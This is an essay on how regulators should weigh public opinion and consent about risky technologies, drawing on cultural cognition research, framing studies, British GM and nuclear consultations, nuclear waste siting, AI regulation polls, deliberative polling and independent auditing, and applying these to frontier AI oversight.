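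In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition results from bounded rationality, the ordinary limits on how well people think, and is not an alternative to it. He argued that members of a group share mistaken beliefs largely because they influence one another. He agreed that officials shouldn't neglect people's values, but thought "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact".

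Kahan spent much of the next decade testing that reply, as he recounts in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016). In one experiment, he and his colleagues asked about 1,100 Americans to interpret a table of results. One version was about a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream can look effective because 223 is the largest number. Fewer than half of the participants interpreted the results correctly, and people who were good with numbers did best.

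Another version used the same numbers to describe crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Here, numerical skill helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives were furthest apart, as in the 2012 study of climate risks.

This result seemed to be strong evidence against Sunstein's view that careless thinking causes such divisions, but it may not be reliable. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand looked for the same pattern in a large, randomly recruited American sample and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. It is therefore still unclear whether more careful thinking would narrow such disputes.

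The two sides were closer on policy than their titles suggest. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, maintained that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular views of risk as faulty reasoning. They also admitted that they had overstated their position if they seemed to want governments to respect every such view, however mistaken. Kahan also worried that a law responding to public fears might impose one group's morality on everyone else. He suggested that the dry language of cost-benefit analysis might be useful because it hides the cultural contest, but described himself as "very uncertain and ambivalent" about whether that was a good enough defence.

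One way to tell an error from a value is to ask what a person would want if she learned her facts were wrong. For example, a mother might oppose an HPV vaccine requirement because she thinks the vaccine is dangerous. If good evidence of its safety would change her mind, a health department can reasonably discount her opposition while trying to inform her. If she would still object because she thinks parents should decide, her objection reflects a value that safety data don't address. Analysts can't distinguish these cases through cost-benefit analysis, because they estimate her values from what people will pay instead of asking her. For frontier AI, the facts are often unsettled, so officials will rarely be entitled to call either a fear of losing control or a lack of that fear an error.

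### Whether there is a public will to follow

Sunstein and Kahan both assume that people hold values definite enough for a government to respect. Bartels (2003) argues in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?* that these values don't amount to a public will on particular policies. On his view, which resembles Zaller's, people have real attitudes, but those attitudes are partial and often conflict. People lack preferences in the sense of a complete and consistent ranking of the options, so asking a different question can produce a different majority.

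In ordinary polls, answers have shifted with the wording and order of the questions. In 1950, 36% of Americans would let communist journalists report from the United States, but the share rose to 73% when pollsters asked beforehand whether the Soviet Union should admit American journalists. In the mid-1980s, 20–25% said the country spent too little on "welfare", while 63–65% said so of "assistance to the poor". Between 44% and 48% would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, but only about half as many would "forbid" it.

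The wording of a ballot measure can also affect whether it passes. In 1997, opponents of affirmative action in Houston collected support for a measure against discrimination and "preferential treatment", wording that polls suggested would pass. The city council reworded the measure to ask voters whether the city should stop using affirmative action in hiring and contracting. Both versions would have changed the law in the same way, but the reworded one lost 55% to 45%.

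Bartels sees no neutral way to decide which wording revealed what Houston wanted. No question can mention every relevant consideration, so somebody has to choose which to include. This is true even if one prefers a question that reminds people of more of them, as the one about American journalists did. He also doubts that deliberation, in which a sample of citizens studies an issue together for a few days of "democracy camp", would reconcile people's views of welfare with their views of assistance to the poor. Without a theory of which frames are fair, he thinks, democracy may amount to little more than an occasional popular veto on what politicians do.

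The argument is powerful but too general. Some opinions hardly change with the wording of the question, such as the majority view that AI is moving too fast. Houston voters may also have had a clear preference about affirmative action but not realised that a ban on "preferential treatment" would end it, a misunderstanding that a better explanation could correct. Still, his point holds for many detailed rules on AI, about which most people have never formed a view.

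### Competition and representation

Druckman (2001) challenged two common beliefs about framing, that it shows citizens base their opinions on arbitrary information and that elites use it to manipulate them. People responded to a frame from Colin Powell but ignored one from Jerry Springer, which looks more like taking advice from someone credible than being fooled. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman found that strong arguments on opposite sides largely cancelled out. Druckman also found that, in problems like the disease problem, the effect of wording shrank or vanished when people saw the opposite wording or discussed the problem with others who had.

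A regulator could give more weight to opinions that people form after hearing both sides from sources they trust. But if the opposing arguments cancel out, people return to roughly the views they started with, which is little help on a subject they had barely considered. Persuasive arguments also aren't always accurate. Both sides need comparable means of being heard, and people may trust a source for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of AI.

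In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, the political theorist Lisa Disch (2011) traces "the dilemma of democratic competence" to what scholars expect of democracy. They want governments to respond to preferences that already exist, so when they find that preferences depend on context, they conclude that citizens are incompetent. Disch rejects this expectation because representatives partly create the groups and demands they speak for. People who dislike working under a chatbot's supervision may not think of themselves as a constituency until a union or a politician describes them as one.

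In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch says people want to control their representatives but also want them to be creative. A fully controlled representative is only a delegate, without the freedom to do things for voters that they had not thought to ask for.

If leaders help to form public opinion, influence alone can't discredit it. Disch's test is reflexivity, which is roughly whether the political system as a whole invites objections and lets people revise what others have claimed in their name. This would count against Build American AI's advertisements, which promoted a national standard without explaining what it would contain, since supporters can't object to an undisclosed position. It would count equally against a safety group that did the same. The test's weakness is that nobody has a measure of reflexivity,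 so an official who wants a rule can easily convince herself that opponents have had their say.

### Why acceptance does not establish acceptability

Even a stable, well-informed majority can accept a risk that it has no right to impose on others. Taebi (2016) therefore argues in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* that regulators need to examine whether a risk is ethically acceptable as well as whether the public accepts it. Taebi, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, objects to treating public opposition as a marketing problem, because this shifts attention from why people object to how to stop them.

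A proposed uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana seemed to have local consent. The company asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and some did. It didn't tell them that the plant would enrich uranium, and it gave no estimate of the probability of an accident. It also consulted communities further away and left out those closest to the site. In 1997 a federal licensing board refused to approve the plant until officials had investigated whether race influenced the choice of site, since the nearest residents were nearly all Black.

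Better information and wider consultation could have repaired much of that process, but they can't help when the people at risk are unable to take part. Taebi considers proposals for several countries to share one nuclear waste site. Sharing would benefit later generations because it allows a choice of the safest rock and leaves fewer places where someone could dig into the waste by accident. But one country must take the others' waste, and a poor country may agree because it needs the money. The arrangement might exploit that country even though its acceptance is genuine. No one can ask later generations which of these considerations should prevail.

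Loss of control over a frontier AI system could affect people who had no say in accepting the risk, both in other countries and in future generations. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote to accept a worldwide risk would leave out 96% of the living people exposed to it. If the harm were extinction, it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. Philosophers disagree about whether those people could be wronged, but the existing 96% clearly could. A referendum in one country can settle how its citizens share a risk among themselves, but it doesn't give them permission to impose that risk on others.

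Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict. A patient can refuse an operation, but few technologies could go ahead if each person exposed to them had a veto. Taebi doesn't want philosophers to decide alone either, because local people know things that outsiders miss and have a right to learn about and influence the risks they face. He proposes combining public views with ethical analysis through wide reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls. People go back and forth between judgements about particular cases, general principles and moral theories, revising each until they fit together. Surveys and interviews would supply many of the judgements. The method makes people give reasons, but two groups could each reach a consistent position and still disagree.

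### Manufactured calm and manufactured alarm

The gap between acceptance and acceptability limits campaigners on both sides. A model does not become safer when an industry's advertisements make people less afraid of it, or more dangerous when a film-maker doubles the audience for a warning by putting "murder" in its title. If a campaign could win 60% support for a technology whether or not it was safe, then 60% support after the campaign is no evidence of safety, and the same reasoning applies to 60% opposition.

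Sponsored messages can still be true. British supporters of nuclear power had a commercial reason to mention carbon emissions, and reactors do emit very little carbon. Likewise, a warning about AI may be correct even if a rival company sponsors it. Officials should discount the shift in opinion that a campaign produced and examine the campaign's evidence separately.

It is reasonable to be more cautious about irreversible harm, because a catastrophe, unlike a delay, can't be undone. Sunstein allows a similar exception. Some people would treat false alarm more leniently for this reason, but the argument supports weighing the possible harms differently whatever the polls show, and doesn't make public alarm evidence of danger. Caution can also harm people, as when resistance to GM crops helped to delay Golden Rice, which was developed to reduce the vitamin A deficiency that blinds and kills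 children.

### One rule under two wordings

Suppose a regulator proposes banning the release of any frontier model until an independent laboratory has tested it for dangerous abilities. In an invented poll, each half of a random sample sees a different but accurate description of the rule. Support is 70% when the question mentions safety tests for the most powerful systems and 45% when it mentions government permission and a delay.

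Support of 70% under the first wording and 45% under the second gives only a range for firm support. The percentage of people who would back the rule under both wordings is between 15 (70 + 45 − 100) and 45. The percentage whose answer depends on the wording is 115 minus twice the percentage who back both, so it could be anything from 25 to 85. If the second wording wins over no one who opposed the rule under the first, 45% are firmly in favour, 30% are firmly against, and the remaining 25% decide which side has a majority.

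None of the scholars discussed such a rule, but their arguments point to different responses.

| Position | What the regulator would do |
|---|---|
| Breyer | Set both figures aside and compare the harm this rule would prevent with what the same effort could prevent elsewhere |
| Sunstein | Find out whether the gap rests on a mistake, such as thinking that a six-week test takes years, then weigh costs and benefits with extra caution about catastrophe |
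| Slovic | Find out which features of the risk trouble people, such as having no choice about it, and count them as reasons for the rule |
| Kahan | See which groups change their answers. If it is mostly individualists who dislike government permission, look for a design that gives officials a smaller role |
| Bartels | Claim no mandate from either figure, and defend the choice of wording openly |
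| Druckman | Give most weight to what people think after hearing both descriptions from credible sources |
| Disch | Argue publicly for the rule, and make sure that opponents can organise and force a rethink |
| Taebi | Ask who bears the risk but was not in the poll, and whether the decision could be justified to them |

Most of these responses are compatible. Before deciding, a regulator could correct the mistake about delay, find out who objects to government permission and why, and consider people abroad. The regulator would then use the polls to help design the rule, but not to settle whether the risk is acceptable.

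The positions conflict more sharply if only 30% back the rule under every fair wording and it mainly protects foreigners or later generations. Taebi's argument could still require the rule, because the majority would be declining to protect other people. But under Bartels's popular veto, voters could still elect a legislature that repeals it. So a regulator may have a practical reason to seek public support even when the lack of it is no moral argument against the rule.

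## How oversight can test and earn public consent

Regulators can set up a process to find out what people think after hearing both sides. Britain did this on GM crops in 2003 and on nuclear power in 2006 and 2007, but none of these exercises gave ministers a mandate they could rely on.

### GM Nation?

The British government sponsored the public debate GM Nation? to help it decide whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. An independent board ran the debate and tried to stop the sponsor from setting the question. In November 2002 the board held nine workshops, eight of them with people with no involvement in the issue, and based the later questionnaire on the discussions. For six weeks in June and July 2003, anyone could attend a public meeting or fill in a form. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) reports an estimated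 20,000 people at the meetings and 36,553 completed forms.

The people who filled in the forms were overwhelmingly hostile to GM crops. The official report, which the campaign site GMWatch reprinted in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), says that 54% never wanted to see GM crops grown in the United Kingdom and 2% would accept them in any circumstances. Because these people had chosen to respond, the evaluators commissioned a survey of 1,363 people, which the polling firm MORI began the day after the debate ended. The survey used the same attitude questions, and MORI's *GM Food* gives the results.

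| View of GM crops or food | Agreed on the debate's forms | Agreed in the representative survey |
|---|---|---|
| We don't know enough about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
| They could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| They could benefit consumers, for example through cheaper food | 14% | 45% |

The forms gave a fair estimate of how many people worried about GM food but a very poor one of how many saw benefits in it. In the survey, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) conclude in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* that opinion was fragmented, with much ambivalence as well as outright opposition. They recommend adding a representative survey whenever an exercise like this is meant to measure public attitudes.

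As its own check, the board had also recruited 77 people to reflect the population, divided them into ten groups and had each group meet twice. In the two weeks between meetings, participants read about GM and kept diaries. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, they preferred delaying GM crops to banning them. As they learned more, they became more convinced of the medical benefits but more worried about the risks.

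The board took this as evidence that people at the open meetings were not very different from the general public. Two critics writing in *Nature* reasonably objected to treating the groups as a control group. Even a random sample of 77 has a margin of error of about 11 points, and people who have spent two weeks studying GM food no longer resemble people who haven't. The groups are better evidence of what people might think once informed than of what the public thought at the time.

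National opinion was also less settled than either side claimed. MORI's surveys found 56% opposed to GM food in February 2003, 46% in June and 36% after the debate. Support stayed at 13% or 14%, so most people who stopped opposing it seem to have moved to "neither" or "don't know". Few people took part in the debate, so it probably doesn't explain the fall in opposition. The last survey also asked many more questions about risk, which may have affected the answers.

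Rowe and colleagues, the debate's official but unpaid evaluators, judged it against criteria such as representativeness, independence, resources and influence on policy. They found that participants mostly enjoyed the meetings and thought they were run fairly. But participants were unrepresentative, time was short, and the board was slow to say what the debate was for. The evaluators received a list of its aims only after the first workshop. Later policy followed other concerns, with no clear input from the debate.

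Ministers were wrong to promise to listen without saying beforehand what kind of result would change their plans. Whatever they then decided, opponents could say that they had made up their minds before listening. But ministers would also have been wrong to do whatever respondents wanted, given who filled in the forms.

### The nuclear consultations

The government did set the question on nuclear power. In 2003 it promised to hold a full public consultation before changing its policy of not supporting new reactors. It consulted in 2006 and announced its support for new reactors that July. Greenpeace sued, and in February 2007 the High Court ruled that the decision was unlawful.

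Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007), a summary from the chambers of one of Greenpeace's barristers, gives the judge's reasons. The consultation paper described issues but made no proposal that people could support or oppose, and it gave them too little information for an intelligent response. It also misled them about the views of the government's advisers on nuclear waste, whose draft report came out two weeks after the consultation closed.

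Courts rarely rule a consultation unlawful. In *Greenpeace Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State*, the judge stressed that a consultation can have several flaws and still be lawful, and that it is unlawful only if it has gone "clearly and radically wrong". Courts can therefore stop the worst consultations, but a consultation that passes this test isn't necessarily good.

The government tried again in 2007, this time saying openly that it was inclined to let companies build reactors. It hired a research firm, Opinion Leader, to hold day-long events for the public in nine places. Participants read handouts, watched videos and discussed the arguments before giving their views. The results favoured new reactors.

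Greenpeace complained that the materials were biased, and the Market Research Standards Board, which enforces the research industry's code of conduct, upheld part of the complaint. The board found that some of the information was inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced, and that this created a real risk of leading people towards an answer. Environmental groups, energy companies and others had commented on drafts, but the ministry that wanted the reactors decided how to respond to the final round of comments. Opinion Leader approved the ministry's changes without having seen all the comments, kept no record of what had changed and did no final review. The government stood by its nuclear policy, as Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach* reports.

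The board did not establish that fair materials would have changed the result, and nobody can tell, because everyone saw the same materials. A sponsor could test this by letting opponents write the briefing for a randomly chosen half of the tables. If both halves reached similar conclusions, the result would be much harder to dismiss.

### Letting a community refuse

A community that might host a nuclear waste site can give consent, rather than just an opinion, if it has the power to refuse. In 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site the Department of Energy would study, although Nevada had no nuclear power stations. The state's governor vetoed the site in 2002, but Congress overrode him. The Obama administration later abandoned the project.

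Money would probably not have overcome Nevadans' opposition to a nuclear waste repository. *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* reports a survey of 1,001 Nevadans in which rebates of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 a year for 20 years did not significantly reduce opposition. Residents' willingness to accept the repository depended on how serious they thought the risk was to future generations, and that depended partly on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to manage it.

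Finland and Sweden gave municipalities a veto over nuclear waste repositories. The council of Eurajoki in Finland voted for a repository in 2000, by 20 votes to 7. In Sweden, the nuclear industry's waste company asked municipalities to volunteer in 1992. Two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, allowed early studies but then voted against going further, and the company left. It eventually chose Östhammar, whose council approved the repository in 2020. That approval is more convincing because the company had already shown it would accept a refusal.

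Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, so the veto may not explain why they differed from Nevada. Their residents knew the industry and many worked in it. The two northern municipalities had no reactors and said no, as Nevada did. A veto may therefore work mainly by directing developers towards places that are already willing.

The council's approval can also hide disagreement. *Where to put nuclear waste?* (2012) reports that affluent men in Finland were more often positive about the repository's location than women or disadvantaged people. If councillors are mostly affluent men, their vote will overstate local consent.

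### When payment backfires

The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported the best-known experiment on compensation in 1997. In 1993 they surveyed about 300 people around a village in central Switzerland that was a candidate for a nuclear waste repository, and 50.8% said they would accept it. They then asked the same people whether they would accept it if the Swiss parliament also paid every resident several thousand dollars a year. Acceptance fell to 24.6%, and raising the offer changed hardly anyone's mind.

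Frey and Oberholzer-Gee thought the payment had crowded out a sense of civic duty. Someone may accept a risk out of duty because the waste has to go somewhere, but an offer of money makes the decision a sale, and the price may seem too low. People may also have taken a large payment as a sign of danger, though few respondents said so. Some may have been bargaining, since a survey answer was not binding.

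Other studies give mixed results. *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* reports a large randomised experiment in Germany in which payments to the community did not change acceptance and payments to individuals reduced it. But Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022), in *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, tested a local referendum combined with payments and concluded that together they could overcome local opposition to nuclear waste.

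The power to refuse may explain part of the difference. People may see a payment as part of a fair bargain if they can still vote no, but as a bribe if the decision has already been made. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1996), in *Fair siting procedures*, found that people were more willing to host an unwanted facility if they considered the rules for choosing the site fair, even after accounting for expected risks and economic effects. Sweden's nuclear companies also promised money to both of their final candidates, and because the larger share went to the one that did not get the repository, the offer was hard to mistake for a bribe.

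Developers of AI data centres face a similar choice, and these results suggest offering residents a vote before offering them cheaper electricity. The results also make it harder to use a discount to find out why people object, because some people who still object after being offered one may resent the discount itself.

Towns can't use local vetoes to decide whether to accept the risk of losing control of a frontier system, because a town that refuses a data centre still faces that risk. Consent to frontier AI has to come through national or international rules.

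### What people want from AI rules

The best international evidence on those rules comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

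- The aim was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred government to firms and international rules to national ones, but those gaps were about a quarter as large.

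The 12 points are easy to misread. Because people had to choose one proposal from each pair, the gap means that they chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. In roughly 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, which pulls both figures towards 50%. If x is how often people chose safety when the aims differed, then

0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57x = 0.56

so x is about 0.61. When people had to choose between the two aims, about six in ten chose safety. That is a clear preference, but four in ten still went the other way.

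The pooled results also average over differences between countries. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, but was not statistically significant in China. Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by technology firms. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference between the two, so support for international rules was weakest in the two countries whose cooperation would matter most.

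Before choosing, everyone read about both the benefits and the risks of AI, which makes their answers more informative than those from most polls. However, the choice between governments and firms left out independent bodies, which many people may want. Neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government predicted general support for regulating AI. This is some evidence against the view that acceptance depends mainly on trust in the sponsor, although wanting rules is different from accepting a risk.

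American polls with simpler questions find larger majorities. In early 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. Even among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% agreed. In September, a Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

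The Quinnipiac question is better than most because it includes a drawback. Opponents of strict rules usually raise another, that China might take the lead. The polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about that trade-off in April. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still preferred stricter rules. In an earlier survey by the firm, a majority also wanted to maintain America's lead, so voters do care about losing it. Swartz's article does not give the exact shares, so readers cannot tell how much mentioning China reduced support.

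Americans want more AI regulation, but most don't expect the government to do it well. These are the shares with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center.

| Group | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 67% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 54% | 74% |

Democrats support regulation most but now have the least confidence in the government to carry it out. Because the two parties' confidence moved in opposite directions when the presidency changed hands, an AI regulator under close White House control would probably lose one party's confidence after each change of power. The 2003 British survey suggests that people might prefer an independent regulator, since 79% wanted bodies separate from government to regulate GM food and 80% wanted those bodies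 to be separate from industry.

### Briefing people first

Deliberation can test whether people keep such preferences after hearing opposing arguments. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, bring some of those people together with balanced materials and opposing experts, and then repeat the survey.

South Korea provides a good example of a sponsor accepting a result it didn't want. President Moon Jae-in had promised to stop the construction of two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In 2017 his government paused the work and promised to follow the advice of a citizens' panel. In a large initial survey, 36.6% wanted to resume construction, 27.6% wanted to stop it and the rest were undecided. After several weeks of study and a final weekend together, 59.5% of the 471 panel members voted to resume. Construction resumed, although the panel also favoured reducing the country's overall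 use of nuclear power.

Unlike ministers in GM Nation?, the Korean government committed itself before it knew the answer. The result also partly answers Bartels's doubt about deliberation, since most undecided people evidently could reach a view on a specific question. But that view may have depended on how the organisers had presented the choice. Much of the cost of the two reactors had already been spent, for example, which gave supporters an argument they wouldn't have had for a new plant.

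Companies have sponsored some of the largest deliberations on AI. In 2023 Meta paid for a forum, designed by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In 2025 the lab worked with several companies, including Meta, on another forum about AI agents. Participants discussed how products should behave, such as whether a chatbot may act like a person. Companies can reasonably ask their users such questions, but the answers don't show whether participants think anyone should build more powerful systems. A sponsor can limit a debate by choosing its subject, even if every briefing paper is fair.

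Governments can also consult the public too late. Belgium convened 60 randomly selected residents to discuss AI in early 2024, when it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Negotiators had already agreed on the EU's AI Act, the most important law on the subject, so the panel could advise only on later policy.

For frontier AI, a useful deliberation would cover a decision that is still open, such as whether a laboratory must approve a model before its release. Developers and safety campaigners would each write part of the briefing, and a body with no stake in the decision would have the final say on its contents. The organisers would also survey a comparison group that received no briefing, so that they didn't mistake the effect of news during the event for the effect of deliberation. A survey six months later would show whether any changes in opinion lasted.

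### Auditors whom companies choose and pay

A regulator can use deliberation to learn which risks people would accept, but people also need a way to know whether a company has kept to the agreed limits. Outside auditors could provide one.

Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that, according to the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, which is awkward because the deadline for hiring auditors is a month earlier.

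The more serious problem arises when a company picks its own auditor, because an auditor who depends on that company for next year's contract has a reason not to upset it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In results published in 2013, auditors working under the usual system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

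On those numbers, a clean audit report was weak evidence that a plant complied. Of every 100 plants, 59 broke the limit, but auditors passed 93. If the seven they failed were all over the limit, then so were 52 of the 93 that passed, or 56%. Learning that a plant had passed should therefore have lowered a neighbour's estimate of the chance that it was breaking the limit from 59% to 56%.

For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

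Financial auditing is a partial counterexample, because investors find audit reports useful even though companies choose and pay their auditors. But that system depends on legal liability and public inspection. American lawmakers strengthened it in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from the company for other services than for the audit.

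AI auditing lacks many of these supports. An inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model could escape its operators' control. There are also few qualified auditors, and they need access that only the developer can give. Random assignment would therefore be harder than in Gujarat. Every developer could still pay a fee, with a public body assigning the work and a second team repeating some of the tests. Given the Pew figures, that body would need members whom a new president couldn't simply replace.

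An auditor that the company chooses and pays can still find faults, and a company that wants to know about its problems may hire a tough one. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company hired a tough auditor or a lenient one, so the arrangement can improve safety without giving the public much reason for trust. In Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher's terms, even a reliable audit would mainly raise confidence in a company's record, not trust in its values. An auditor who can only write a report probably won't raise that trust, but one who can delay a release might, like the local board with the power to shut the plant in Slovic's study.

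### Checking a claimed mandate

Companies, ministers and campaigners will all claim public support. A few questions help test any such claim, including the popular one that 86% of Americans want independent safety standards for AI.

- Does support survive a different fair wording? Quinnipiac mentioned slower development but not China or who would set the standards. The Change Research survey suggests that a majority would remain, though perhaps a smaller one.
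- Who sponsored the question, and who had the last word on any briefing? Quinnipiac is a university, which is reassuring. A company or campaign group that quotes the figure may still have picked it from several less helpful ones.
- Did people hear the best opposing case? The poll gave respondents one cost in half a sentence, which is much less than the South Korean panel heard.
- Is the answer stable? A single poll can't show this. British opposition to GM food fell by 20 points within eight months of 2003, so it would be wise to repeat the question after a quiet period and after the next incident.
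- Who was left out? The poll covered only American adults.
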